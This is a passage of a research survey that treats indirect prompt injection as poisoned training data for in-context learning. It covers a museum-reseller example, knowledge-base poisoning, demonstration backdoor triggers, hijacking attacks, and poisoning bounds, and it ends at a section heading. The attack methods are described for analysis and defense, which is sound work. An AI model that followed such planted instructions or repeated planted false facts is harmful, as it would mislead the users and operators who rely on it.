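# Prompt injection as poisoned training data for in-context learning

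## What prompt injection, in-context learning and data poisoning are

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and AI assistants. An attacker plants text in the material the model reads, and the text makes the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. In data poisoning, an older attack on machine learning, the attacker changes what a system learns by corrupting part of its training data. The two attacks are linked by in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to the text it is given without any change to its stored parameters. If that text works like training data, then planted text works like poisoned training data, and the bounds and defenses researchers have developed for poisoning might also apply to prompt injection.

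### How an assistant comes to read strangers' text

Before it answers, a model reads one continuous sequence of text called its context. The context window is the maximum length of that sequence. The context usually begins with instructions from the operator, the company or developer that runs the assistant. Next come the conversation so far, sometimes a few worked examples, and any documents or tool results the surrounding software has fetched. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The assistant's context contains an instruction to be concise, an earlier question about a company's income with the answer, a new question about cash flow, and two financial documents from a database. Fetching documents and answering from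 them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Suppose a visitor asks an assistant what a ticket to the city museum costs. The software passes the question to a search engine and pastes the text of the top ten pages into the context beside the question. Nine of the pages correctly give the price as 12 euros, but a dishonest ticket reseller wrote the tenth. Neither the visitor nor the operator chose to consult the reseller, but the reseller's words are now in the same context as theirs.

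Prompt injections can also reach a model by routes other than web search. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) list emails that an assistant processes, code that a programming tool imports from public repositories, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They also found that Bing Chat, running in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, followed instructions hidden from the user on an open web page. Vassilev and colleagues trace many such weaknesses to a design in which the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form field.

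Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user, such as a visitor who types text meant to make the assistant disclose its operator's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker's text arrives through a document, web page or tool result, and the user is often the victim. The museum case is indirect. Indirect injection is the kind that resembles data poisoning, because a direct attacker writes the question, which someone who poisons training data does not usually control.

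The reseller can state a false price of 30 euros on the page, hoping the assistant will repeat it, or include a sentence telling the model to disregard the other pages and send the visitor to the reseller's shop. Both fit the definition of prompt injection above. The nine honest pages contradict the false price by giving true prices, but they don't contradict the instruction, because it makes no claim about the price.

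*InceptionRAG* (2026) uses this distinction to classify attacks on retrieval, then develops an attack that uses only false content. The attack splits a false answer among several documents, none of which states it in full, and the model reaches the answer by combining them. The attack may weaken when retrieval also returns a passage with the true answer, as one would expect if the model weighs passages against each other.

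### Learning without changing the weights

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of in-context learning. When the context reads "Albert Einstein was German; Isaac Newton was English; Thomas Edison was", a model such as GPT-4 continues with "American". The two completed statements are demonstrations, input-output examples that show the model what the task is. The model is not retrained, so its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

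Ordinary supervised learning has two steps. A training algorithm takes a dataset and produces weights, and the model with those weights then answers a new input *x*. In-context learning has one. The weights stay as they were, and the answer is

ŷ = f(S, x),

where f is the fixed model and S is the sequence of demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that precedes the question. When the task is to choose among labels, say "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, the model assigns each label a score as the next piece of text and the highest score wins. Change S and the scores change, though f does not.

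The demonstrations teach the model little in this case. Neither mentions Edison, whose nationality the model had already learned in training. They only show that the sentence should end with a nationality and not with "an inventor". The museum pages, by contrast, supply the fact itself, in prose that isn't divided into inputs and outputs. He and colleagues reasonably count RAG among the applications of in-context learning, but a result about labeled demonstrations does not necessarily hold for retrieved passages.

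### Data poisoning and its aims

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define data poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training dataset to manipulate the model's behavior. They classify attacks by aim in nearly the same way as Vassilev and colleagues.

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. In an early attack on spam filters, the attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter trains on it and then blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless. Other attackers want the model to make a chosen error on one input and otherwise work normally, which makes the damage hard to notice. In one well-known method against image classifiers, the attacker slightly alters a few training images, leaving their labels correct, until the network's internal representation of them is close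 to that of a particular test image. The trained network then misclassifies that test image. The third aim is to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network behaves normally except on images with the patch, which it assigns to that class.

Each of these kinds of poisoning can also be done through a model's context. He et al. aimed for general degradation: they altered words or characters in the demonstrations, or appended short suffixes, and lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 10%. The reseller's false price targets a single question, for which the attacker has chosen the wrong answer. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a hidden trigger. In one version, the attacker puts special wording in the prompt around some of the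 negative demonstrations but leaves every label correct. When the same wording surrounds the user's query, the model tends to answer "negative". This attacker needs more access than the reseller, because the trigger must also appear around the query.

### Where the published taxonomies put them

Sources differ on whether prompt injection counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage that requires control over training data. They place indirect prompt injection at deployment, where the attacker needs "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while running. Yet they list "knowledge base poisoning", which means planting false material in the collection behind a RAG system, as a technique of indirect injection. Under this scheme, the reseller's false price is an injection, even though the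 technique is called poisoning.

Zhao and colleagues instead include prompt injection in their chapter on poisoning in language models, along with pre-training, several kinds of tuning and in-context learning. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that poisoning happens in the training phase, since they also note that in-context learning takes place at inference and modifies no weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also takes a broad view, counting the loading of documents into a RAG system, updates to an assistant's memory and tool descriptions among the places where poisoning can occur. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompt injection and data poisoning as data security problems.

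The disagreement matters because the NIST taxonomy lists different defenses under each heading. The defenses against poisoning are cleaning the training data, voting among models trained on separate portions of it, and certificates, which are proofs that an answer cannot change as long as the attacker corrupts no more than a given number of items. The defenses against indirect injection are detectors, filters that strip instructions from third-party text, and training that teaches a model which sources to trust over others. A designer who looks up only one heading will miss most of the defenses listed under the other.

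The idea that context is data that can be poisoned came from two directions, one of them question answering over document collections. In December 2022, Weller, Khan and colleagues treated planted passages as poisoning of the search collection in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their defense rephrased the question to find more passages that the attacker was less likely to have poisoned, then checked how often the predicted answer appeared in them. It raised the share of exactly correct answers by nearly 20% across varying levels of poisoning. Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection two months later, but they drew their main analogy from computer security, comparing a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs a stranger's code.

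In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) edited only the demonstrations, not the test question. They described their work in terms of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause errors, but one of their findings fits poisoning better. The same altered demonstrations can cause errors on many different questions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the question in advance. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, one set of altered demonstrations caused errors on 72% of questions that were not used to create them.

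He and colleagues explicitly used the term "poisoning" in February 2024, and wrote that to their knowledge they were the first to study in-context learning's vulnerability to it. The claim is fair for attacks on demonstrations that were described as poisoning, but less so for attacks on context in general. Their attacker controls part of the pool from which a user draws demonstrations, but doesn't know the test questions, the model, or how many demonstrations the user will include. They also explained that existing poisoning methods do not transfer directly because most of them exploit the loss function that training minimizes, and in-context learning has no explicit loss function.

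### The comparison, term by term

| In data poisoning | In a context | In the museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The context | The ten retrieved pages |
| Training item | A demonstration or passage | One page |
| Learned weights | The model's temporary internal state | Its state after reading the pages |
| Test point | The user's question | The price of a ticket |
| Poison budget | The text the attacker controls | The reseller's page |

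In the standard notation for the attacker's budget, k is the poison count (the number of corrupted items), n is the total number of items, and ε = k/n is the contamination fraction. Here k = 1, n = 10 and ε = 0.1.

The temporary state is the set of internal values that a model computes as it reads. He and colleagues tested whether this state carries what the model learned from the demonstrations. They gave Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, five demonstrations of a sentiment task and added random noise to its internal values at the final position of the prompt. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when they added noise to every layer than when they added it to only one. Unlike the weights, this state disappears with the context. The attacker's text can outlast it if the assistant copies that text into a memory that it loads in later conversations, a possibility Greshake and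 colleagues raised.

It matters that the training set here is the context rather than the web, because the reseller's page is a negligible share of all the pages a search engine indexes, but the ranking makes it one in ten of those returned. Since the search returns a fixed number of pages, the reseller's page also displaces the honest page that would have come next. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) names deletion of training data as a form of poisoning that deserves more study, and in retrieval, every planted page that is returned also removes another page from the context. The reseller can also roughly predict the question, because a page about museum prices will mostly appear when somebody asks about them.

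The comparison needs three conditions, and the sections that follow test whether real models and real contexts meet them.

The model must treat the items in its context as evidence and estimate its response from them, so that nine pages giving one price count for more than one page giving another. Theorists have likened in-context learning to gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, and to Bayesian inference. On either account, this condition would hold at least roughly. It would fail wherever a model answers from its weights regardless of what the pages contain, or simply carries out a command.

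The items must also be comparable units. A theorem that tolerates k corrupted items out of n is of little use if one item can have as much influence as a hundred others. Pages are not comparable by default. If the reseller's page has 5,000 words and the honest ones have 200 each, the reseller supplies a tenth of the pages but almost three quarters of the words. Injected instructions make this problem worse, because an instruction's influence may have nothing to do with its length.

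Finally, the attacker must control only some of the items. The museum example is set up this way, and the condition is also necessary for defenses such as RobustRAG, which gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Some published attacks do not meet the condition. Wang and colleagues let their search edit any demonstration, as long as each stayed similar to the original, and *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) considers a model publisher who appends text to the demonstrations where users cannot see it. Such attackers can corrupt every item in the context, and a guarantee that assumes a small ε then offers no protection.

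## Two accounts of how a model learns from its context

Whether nine clean pages outweigh one poisoned page depends on how the model combines the items in its context. Theorists have worked out two possible rules. Under the gradient-descent account, the model gives the answer that a small learner would give after one step of training on the demonstrations. Under the Bayesian account, the model infers which task the text most likely belongs to and answers accordingly. Both rules reduce to short formulas, which give different results for how much text an attacker has to corrupt.

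### One training step in one layer

Current language models are transformers. Their layers alternate between attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that processes each position separately. The gradient-descent account is based largely on a construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), where a simplified attention layer carries out one training step on the demonstrations in its input.

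The training step itself is simple. Let each demonstration consist of a list of numbers xᵢ and a numerical label yᵢ. The learner has a list of weights w and predicts the dot product w · x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Its average squared error over n demonstrations is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent moves w a short way in the direction that reduces L fastest, which is −(1/n) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, that direction is (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size 1 therefore sets w to (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input becomes

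ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

The dot product xᵢ · x_query is larger when the two inputs are more alike, so the prediction is an average of the labels that gives more weight to demonstrations resembling the question.

An attention layer can produce the same number without any training. For every position in the text, the layer computes three vectors, called the key, the value and the query. To update the question's position, it takes the dot product of the question's query with each key, multiplies each value by the result, and adds them up. Standard attention first applies softmax, which turns the dot products into positive numbers that sum to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out. If the layer's weights are set so that demonstration i has the key xᵢ and the value yᵢ, the question has the query x_query, and the sum is multiplied by 1/n, then the output is (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query),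 exactly the prediction above. The question's own position adds nothing to the sum because its label entry is zero.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems with ten demonstrations each, then compared its predictions on 10,000 new problems with those of one gradient step. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, and their errors grew equally fast when the inputs were larger than in training. A stack of five layers did better than five plain gradient steps, but matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was weaker when they restored softmax. They limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

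Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training a linear attention layer on such problems, from suitable starting weights, leads to the prediction

ŷ = x_query · Γ⁻¹ ((1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ).

The matrix Γ corrects for the spread and correlation of the inputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and the training prompts are long, Γ is close to the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the simple average. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one gradient step.

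Two details of this result matter for poisoning. First, Zhang and colleagues built the division by n into the layer, so it was not learned in training. Second, Γ stays fixed after training. The layer still works when the demonstrations' labels follow an unfamiliar rule, but it fails when their inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Honest demonstrations may never differ that much, but an attacker who writes demonstrations can choose the inputs as well as the labels.

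### Context as a change to the weights

The results so far are about linear regression with a very simple layer. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result for attention followed by an MLP. It proves that, for any given question, reading a context has the same effect as a small change to the MLP's weights.

Let a be the output of attention at the question's position when the context is absent, and let a_C be the output when it is present. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes the MLP treat a as it would have treated a_C, so that (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. The smallest change that does this is

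ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and the product reduces to W(a_C − a), the difference the context made. The matrix ΔW has rank one, so it changes the layer's response along a single input direction and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to it.

The theorem requires little more than that the vector a not be zero. The version above covers one block without skip connections, the paths that carry a layer's input around it. A longer version covers full stacks with skip connections but adds an extra vector to the weight change. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million.

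ΔW depends on the question, so no single weight change reproduces a context's effect exactly for every question. The formula also holds for any text, and even for an untrained network, which learns nothing useful from its context. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive weight changes as the model reads each token have the form of gradient steps, but they note that any sequence of changes can be written algebraically in that form. Their evidence that the changes amount to learning comes from linear regression, where the changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data.

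The theorem also applies to part of a context. If a is the attention output with nine museum pages and a_C is the output with all ten pages, ΔW measures what the reseller's page contributed. This makes precise the idea that a planted page alters the model's temporary state as poisoned data alters learned weights. But the theorem applies equally to a false price and to a command, so it doesn't show whether the model weighs the pages against one another.

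### Inferring the task

In the Bayesian account, a model learns from its context by inferring the hidden pattern behind it, a skill it acquires by learning to predict ordinary documents. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognizes this pattern early predicts the rest better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models use the same skill on demonstrations. A few names followed by nationalities are unlike any normal biography, but they are strong evidence for one hidden pattern, or concept, and the model continues that pattern.

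Xie and colleagues did not consider an attacker, but their reasoning extends to one directly. Let A be the task the attacker wants the model to perform, H the honest task, and S a context of n items O₁, …, Oₙ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given the context is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the context under that task. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for H gives the odds of A against H. If the items are independent once the task is known, the probability of the context is a product over items, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

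log [p(A | S) / p(H | S)] = log [p(A) / p(H)] + Σ log [p(Oᵢ | A) / p(Oᵢ | H)].

The posterior log-odds on the left equal the prior log-odds plus one evidence term per item. An item raises the total if it is more probable under the attacker's task than under the honest task, and lowers it if it is less probable.

The independence is only approximate, since the model learned from continuous documents and not from lists of separate examples. Xie and colleagues prove that the error per example stays bounded if delimiters such as line breaks separate the examples and are not much more likely under one task than another. As examples accumulate, the model's inference converges on the correct task if each example carries more information about the task than the unnatural format destroys. The task must also be one the model learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The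 proof drastically simplifies real text by treating documents as the output of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that step between unobserved states. On synthetic documents of that kind, both transformers and an older type of network learned from demonstrations, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

Invented numbers show how the sum behaves. Suppose the prior log-odds are −10 in natural logarithms, which makes the attacker's task about 22,000 times less likely than the honest one. Each poisoned demonstration adds 0.5 and each honest one subtracts 0.5. With k poisoned and h honest demonstrations, the log-odds are

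−10 + 0.5(k − h).

The attacker needs 20 more poisoned demonstrations than honest ones to reach even odds. Thirty poisoned demonstrations with no honest ones give log-odds of +5, a probability of 99.3%.

If the attacker instead writes one strong instruction worth +12, the log-odds rise to +2, a probability of 88%. The same increase would take 24 poisoned demonstrations. Four honest demonstrations would bring the odds back to even, and ten would cut the probability to about 5%, but only if they count as evidence against the attacker's task. The honest museum pages don't contradict a command to recommend the reseller's shop, so each may contribute zero, in which case the log-odds stay at +2 however many pages the search returns.

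### Count or fraction

The two formulas give different answers to a practical question: does an attacker need a certain share of the context or a certain amount of text? To compare them, let every demonstration resemble the question equally, so that xᵢ · x_query = 1, and give the honest answer the value +1 and the attacker's answer −1. The gradient-descent formula becomes

ŷ = (h − k)/n = 1 − 2ε.

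The attacker's answer wins once the contamination fraction ε exceeds one half, regardless of n. The Bayesian sum depends on the net count k − h.

| Poisoned (k) | Honest (h) | Fraction (ε) | Average (ŷ) | Log-odds | Probability of attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.60 | −0.2 | −9 | 0.01% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 80 | 0.60 | −0.2 | +10 | 99.995% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
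| 510 | 490 | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0 | 50% |

If the fraction of poisoned items stays at 0.60 as the context grows, the average stays the same, but the Bayesian probability rises from almost zero to near certainty. The Bayesian odds depend on the surplus of poisoned items, so they are the same for any context with a surplus of 20, whatever the fraction. The two accounts differ most when the context contains a single demonstration, written by the attacker. The attacker then wins outright under the average, while the Bayesian log-odds rise only from −10 to −9.5.

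The right safeguard depends on which account is correct. If the model averages over the items in its context, an operator should limit the share of the context that any one outside source can supply. If the model sums over them, limiting the number of items from that source protects better, and a long context becomes dangerous once the attacker supplies most of it.

This contrast comes from comparing the formulas of Xie and Zhang and their colleagues, none of whom draw it themselves. It depends on two choices that a real model may not share. The first is dividing by n, the number of demonstrations. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the scaling in von Oswald's construction has to change with the number of demonstrations, and that nobody has explained how a pretrained model would arrive at it. Without the division,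 and with nonzero starting weights, a gradient step gives an initial prediction plus a sum over demonstrations, which is the same form as the log-odds. The second choice is to allow only two tasks. A Bayesian who estimates a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, ends up close to the observed fraction after many flips. The effect of poisoning therefore depends on whether a model adds up evidence or averages it, and both accounts have versions of each kind.

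Measurements on a language model point to something in between. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, up to 128 examples of a chatbot answering yes-or-no questions in an unusual character, such as that of a narcissist. They then measured how often the model answered a new question in character. Without other interventions, the log-odds followed

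b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b stands for the prior log-odds, and γ and α are constants that they fitted to the data. The probability of an answer in character stayed low at first, rose steeply, then leveled off. The full formula also covers activation steering, in which the experimenter directly alters the model's internal values. Its predictions for steering strengths held out of the fitting correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98. Other researchers have fitted similar Bayesian scaling laws to in-context learning.

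The exponent shows that evidence accumulated, but more slowly than in a plain sum. Bigelow and colleagues obtain this by multiplying the total evidence by a discount of N^(−α). All their examples favored the same character, so they did not test contexts that mix honest and poisoned items. If the same discount applied to a mixture, the evidence would be proportional to

(k − h)N^(−α) = (2ε − 1)N^(1−α).

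When α = 0, this is the plain sum, and the result depends on the net count. When α = 1, it depends only on the fraction, and for values in between it depends on both. In the worked example, a context with 60% poison needs 100 demonstrations to reach even odds if α = 0, but 10,000 if α = 0.5. An experiment that varied k and n separately could show which value of α describes a poisoned context.

### Tests of the gradient-descent account

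Shen and colleagues asked whether gradient descent explains how an ordinary pretrained model learns from its context, rather than a small network trained only on regression problems. They gave LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, one to eight demonstrations of four text-classification tasks. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the same demonstrations and compared the ten most probable next tokens in each case. These tokens overlapped more between two in-context runs with the demonstrations in different orders than between an in-context run and a fine-tuned copy.

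The small learner in von Oswald's construction might occupy only part of the network, so Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning just the value weights of one layer, but the gap remained. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than in-context learning. The model's accuracy was 49% after fine-tuning on eight film-review snippets and 75% after fine-tuning on 512, comparable to in-context learning from a few demonstrations.

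The order of examples is a problem for both accounts. Reordering the terms of an average or a sum doesn't change the result, but LLaMA-7B's answers changed when Shen and colleagues reordered the same eight demonstrations. They changed more than under versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time, where order is expected to have some effect. An attacker who controls where the poison appears may therefore gain an advantage that neither k nor ε measures.

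These results are strong evidence against a literal equivalence, but Shen and colleagues could not test every subset of weights that might contain a small learner, and they called the question open. Their model is also several generations old. Most later theory makes weaker claims. For example, the theorem of Dherin and colleagues guarantees a weight change but not a useful training step. The equivalence also has difficulties in the regression setting, where hijacking attacks computed against gradient descent fail to transfer to trained transformers.

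### What wrong labels do

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that changing the labels in demonstrations did little harm to the performance of models at the time. This suggests that in-context learning differs from ordinary training, which wrong labels would ruin. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out.

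The gradient-descent formula cannot explain this finding. With random labels, the terms yᵢxᵢ tend to cancel, so the prediction carries no information. The Bayesian account explains it better, because the inputs themselves are evidence of what the task is. Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples reduce the error, even when the number of examples stays the same. A list of film reviews with wrong labels still looks more like sentiment classification than anything else, and the model has already learned to classify sentiment. On this account, an attacker who only flips labels adds very little evidence per demonstration.

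Later work showed that the result does not hold for all models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently instead of randomizing them. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while large ones followed the reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news and tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. As examples accumulated, the model adopted the new meanings along the same kind of curve as in the character experiments. In Bayesian terms, the model has a strong prior against the reversed task and each label is weak evidence for it, but enough labels overcome the prior. Evidence that a few flipped labels are harmless therefore doesn't show that many would be, or that a few would be harmless in a larger model.

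### Tests of the Bayesian account

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data does not matter. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and gives heads a probability of 60%. The model then generates the next 25 flips, which are added to its context, and gives a new probability. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so although individual answers will vary, the probability averaged over many such continuations should still be 60%.

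For coin flips, most models passed when the invented continuation was short, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When the continuation was twice as long as the original data, more models drifted outside the range expected of a Bayesian learner. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

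This drift could make poisoning worse. If a model writes several steps before it answers, each step becomes part of its context. Text the model wrote under the influence of a planted passage might then act as further evidence for the attacker's task, although the attacker supplied only the passage. Falck and colleagues did not test this, and they used small, synthetic datasets.

The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and two later papers explain such failures more favorably. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also used biased coins and attributed errors more to poor priors than to faulty updating. A model can start with a wrong belief about coins and still revise it correctly as it sees flips. For poisoning, this would mean that the evidence still adds up as described, and that the uncertainty is in the starting value, which was −10 in the worked example.

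In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of order as the amount by which a model's predictions are worse than an exact Bayesian learner's, and did not take it to refute the Bayesian account. They also compared the models with a learner that has no prior and predicts the frequencies it has observed. The models were closer to the Bayesian learner, most clearly with few observations, and the difference faded as the data grew and the two reference learners converged. A learner without a prior tracks the fraction of poisoned items from the first item on, so the finding suggests that in short contexts the number of poisoned items matters as well as their share, at least for simple frequency-estimation tasks.

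### The same information in context and in training

Research on data poisoning mostly concerns models that learn by changing their weights, so its results apply to learning from context only to the extent that the two kinds of learning are similar. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared them directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote factual statements that could not have been in the models' earlier training data, then supplied the same statements either in the context or as fine-tuning data. The test questions required an inference, such as reversing a stated relation or combining two statements.

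Overall, the models drew such inferences more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning, although fine-tuning sometimes succeeded where earlier work suggested it would fail. If the same is true of false statements, a planted passage in the context can affect answers to questions that the same passage would not affect as fine-tuning data. Suppose the reseller's page says that the museum has handed all its ticket sales to the reseller. An assistant with the page in its context could conclude that the museum's own ticket desk has closed, and tell a visitor so, although no page mentions the desk. Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data may therefore underestimate the range of questions that one planted passage in the context can affect.

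## What poisoning theory proves and when it applies to a context

On the gradient-descent account, a model's answer is an average over the items in its context, and averages are easy to corrupt. Poisoning theory quantifies how easily an attacker can corrupt averages and other ways of learning from data. A lower bound proves that no learner can keep its error below some level against a given attacker, while an upper bound proves that a particular learner can keep its error below some level. Each proof assumes a threat model, which specifies how many items the attacker corrupts, whether the attacker chooses which ones, and what the attacker knows. How far a theorem applies to a context depends on how well its threat model fits that context.

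### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far. Suppose ten web pages estimate the wait at a museum entrance as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 minutes. The mean is 12.5, and so is the median, which for ten numbers is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth. An attacker replaces the lowest estimates with 1,000.

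| Pages replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 111.7 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 408.7 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 507.5 | 508.5 |

An attacker who controls a single page could give the mean any value by choosing a suitable number in place of 1,000, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, here 1/10. The median also moves, but after four replacements it still lies within the range of the honest estimates. The fifth replacement puts the attacker's number in one of the two middle places, so the median's breakdown point is 5/10. Half is a natural limit because, as *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) points out, an attacker with half the data can submit a copy of the honest half shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data then shows which half is honest.

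These facts are arithmetic, so they apply to any numbers that software extracts from a context, whether or not the honest pages are independent. They describe a model only if the model combines numbers in one of these ways. Ordinary training is more like taking the mean, because it minimizes the average loss over the data. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that this makes it vulnerable to outliers, as the mean is. Their remedy is to replace the plain average of the gradients at each step of gradient descent with an estimate that resists outliers.

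The attention layer in von Oswald's construction takes a plain average over the demonstrations, so one demonstration with a large enough input or label can move its prediction anywhere. The attack in the one-example hijacking theorem works this way. The danger is smaller in the earlier example because the labels are +1 or −1, so one corrupted label shifts the average by at most 2/n.

### Error that more data cannot remove

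Below the breakdown point an attacker can still do limited damage. The usual model for this is Huber contamination, in which the learner's data come from the mixture

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here P is the honest distribution and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. Each item is honest with probability 1 − ε, so the attacker writes a random subset of the items.

The lower bound comes from comparing two honest distributions that overlap heavily, such as two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and slightly different means. If the curves are close enough, the attacker can add contamination to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No learner can then determine which mean is the true one, however many items it has. For ε = 0.1, this works for means up to about 0.28σ apart. At that distance, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.14σ in one of the two cases.

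With only honest data, the mean would have a typical error of σ/√n, which is 0.32σ for ten items and 0.14σ for about 50. Ordinary scatter therefore matters more than this floor in a ten-page context, but less with hundreds of demonstrations. The floor also depends on how much honest items vary. If every honest page gives the ticket price as 12 euros, σ is zero and the median recovers the price exactly.

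Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, extended the lower bound on error to linear regression, where no algorithm can guarantee a typical error below order εσ. They also constructed an algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound as the data grow, for any ε below one half. Their attacker can change only the responses (the yᵢ), and only at random positions. The guarantee requires both restrictions. If only a fraction ε of the inputs carry any information, an attacker who chooses which responses to corrupt can corrupt exactly those, leaving the learner nothing to learn from. An attacker limited to random positions but free to rewrite inputs can do similar damage by making uninformative items look informative.

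Retrieval violates both restrictions. If nine of ten pages describe the museum's paintings and one gives a ticket price, the answer depends on that one page, and the reseller can write it from scratch. The guarantee for regression therefore doesn't apply, even though ε is only 0.1.

### The limit of Kearns and Li

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much corruption a learner of yes-or-no rules can tolerate. In their threat model, each example is honest with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise an attacker writes it, knowing the true rule and the learner's internal state and having unlimited computing power. They proved that a learner can achieve error δ only if

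ε < δ / (1 + δ).

In a simplified version of the argument, the museum opens either every day or every day except Monday, and one question in ten is about a Monday. Suppose the learner receives 1,000 honest examples, 100 of them about Mondays, and the attacker adds 100 that give the wrong answer for Mondays. In either case, the learner ends up with 900 examples about other days, 100 that have the museum open on Mondays and 100 that have it closed. Since the data are the same, the learner must give the same answer about Mondays in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong on 10% of all questions.

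The attacker wrote 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 1/11, which equals δ/(1 + δ) for δ = 0.1. More data does not help, because both groups of Monday examples grow together. An attacker who controls more than 1/11 of the data can write honest examples with the surplus. In Kearns and Li's summary, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% corruption.

The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it also applies to language models, provided these examples are their only information about Mondays. But δ is an error rate over many questions, and a context is usually used to answer only one. When a visitor asks about Monday, a search engine returns pages about Monday. Half of those are the attacker's, so the contamination fraction rises from 1/11 in the collection to 1/2 in the context.

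### Coin flips and chosen corruption

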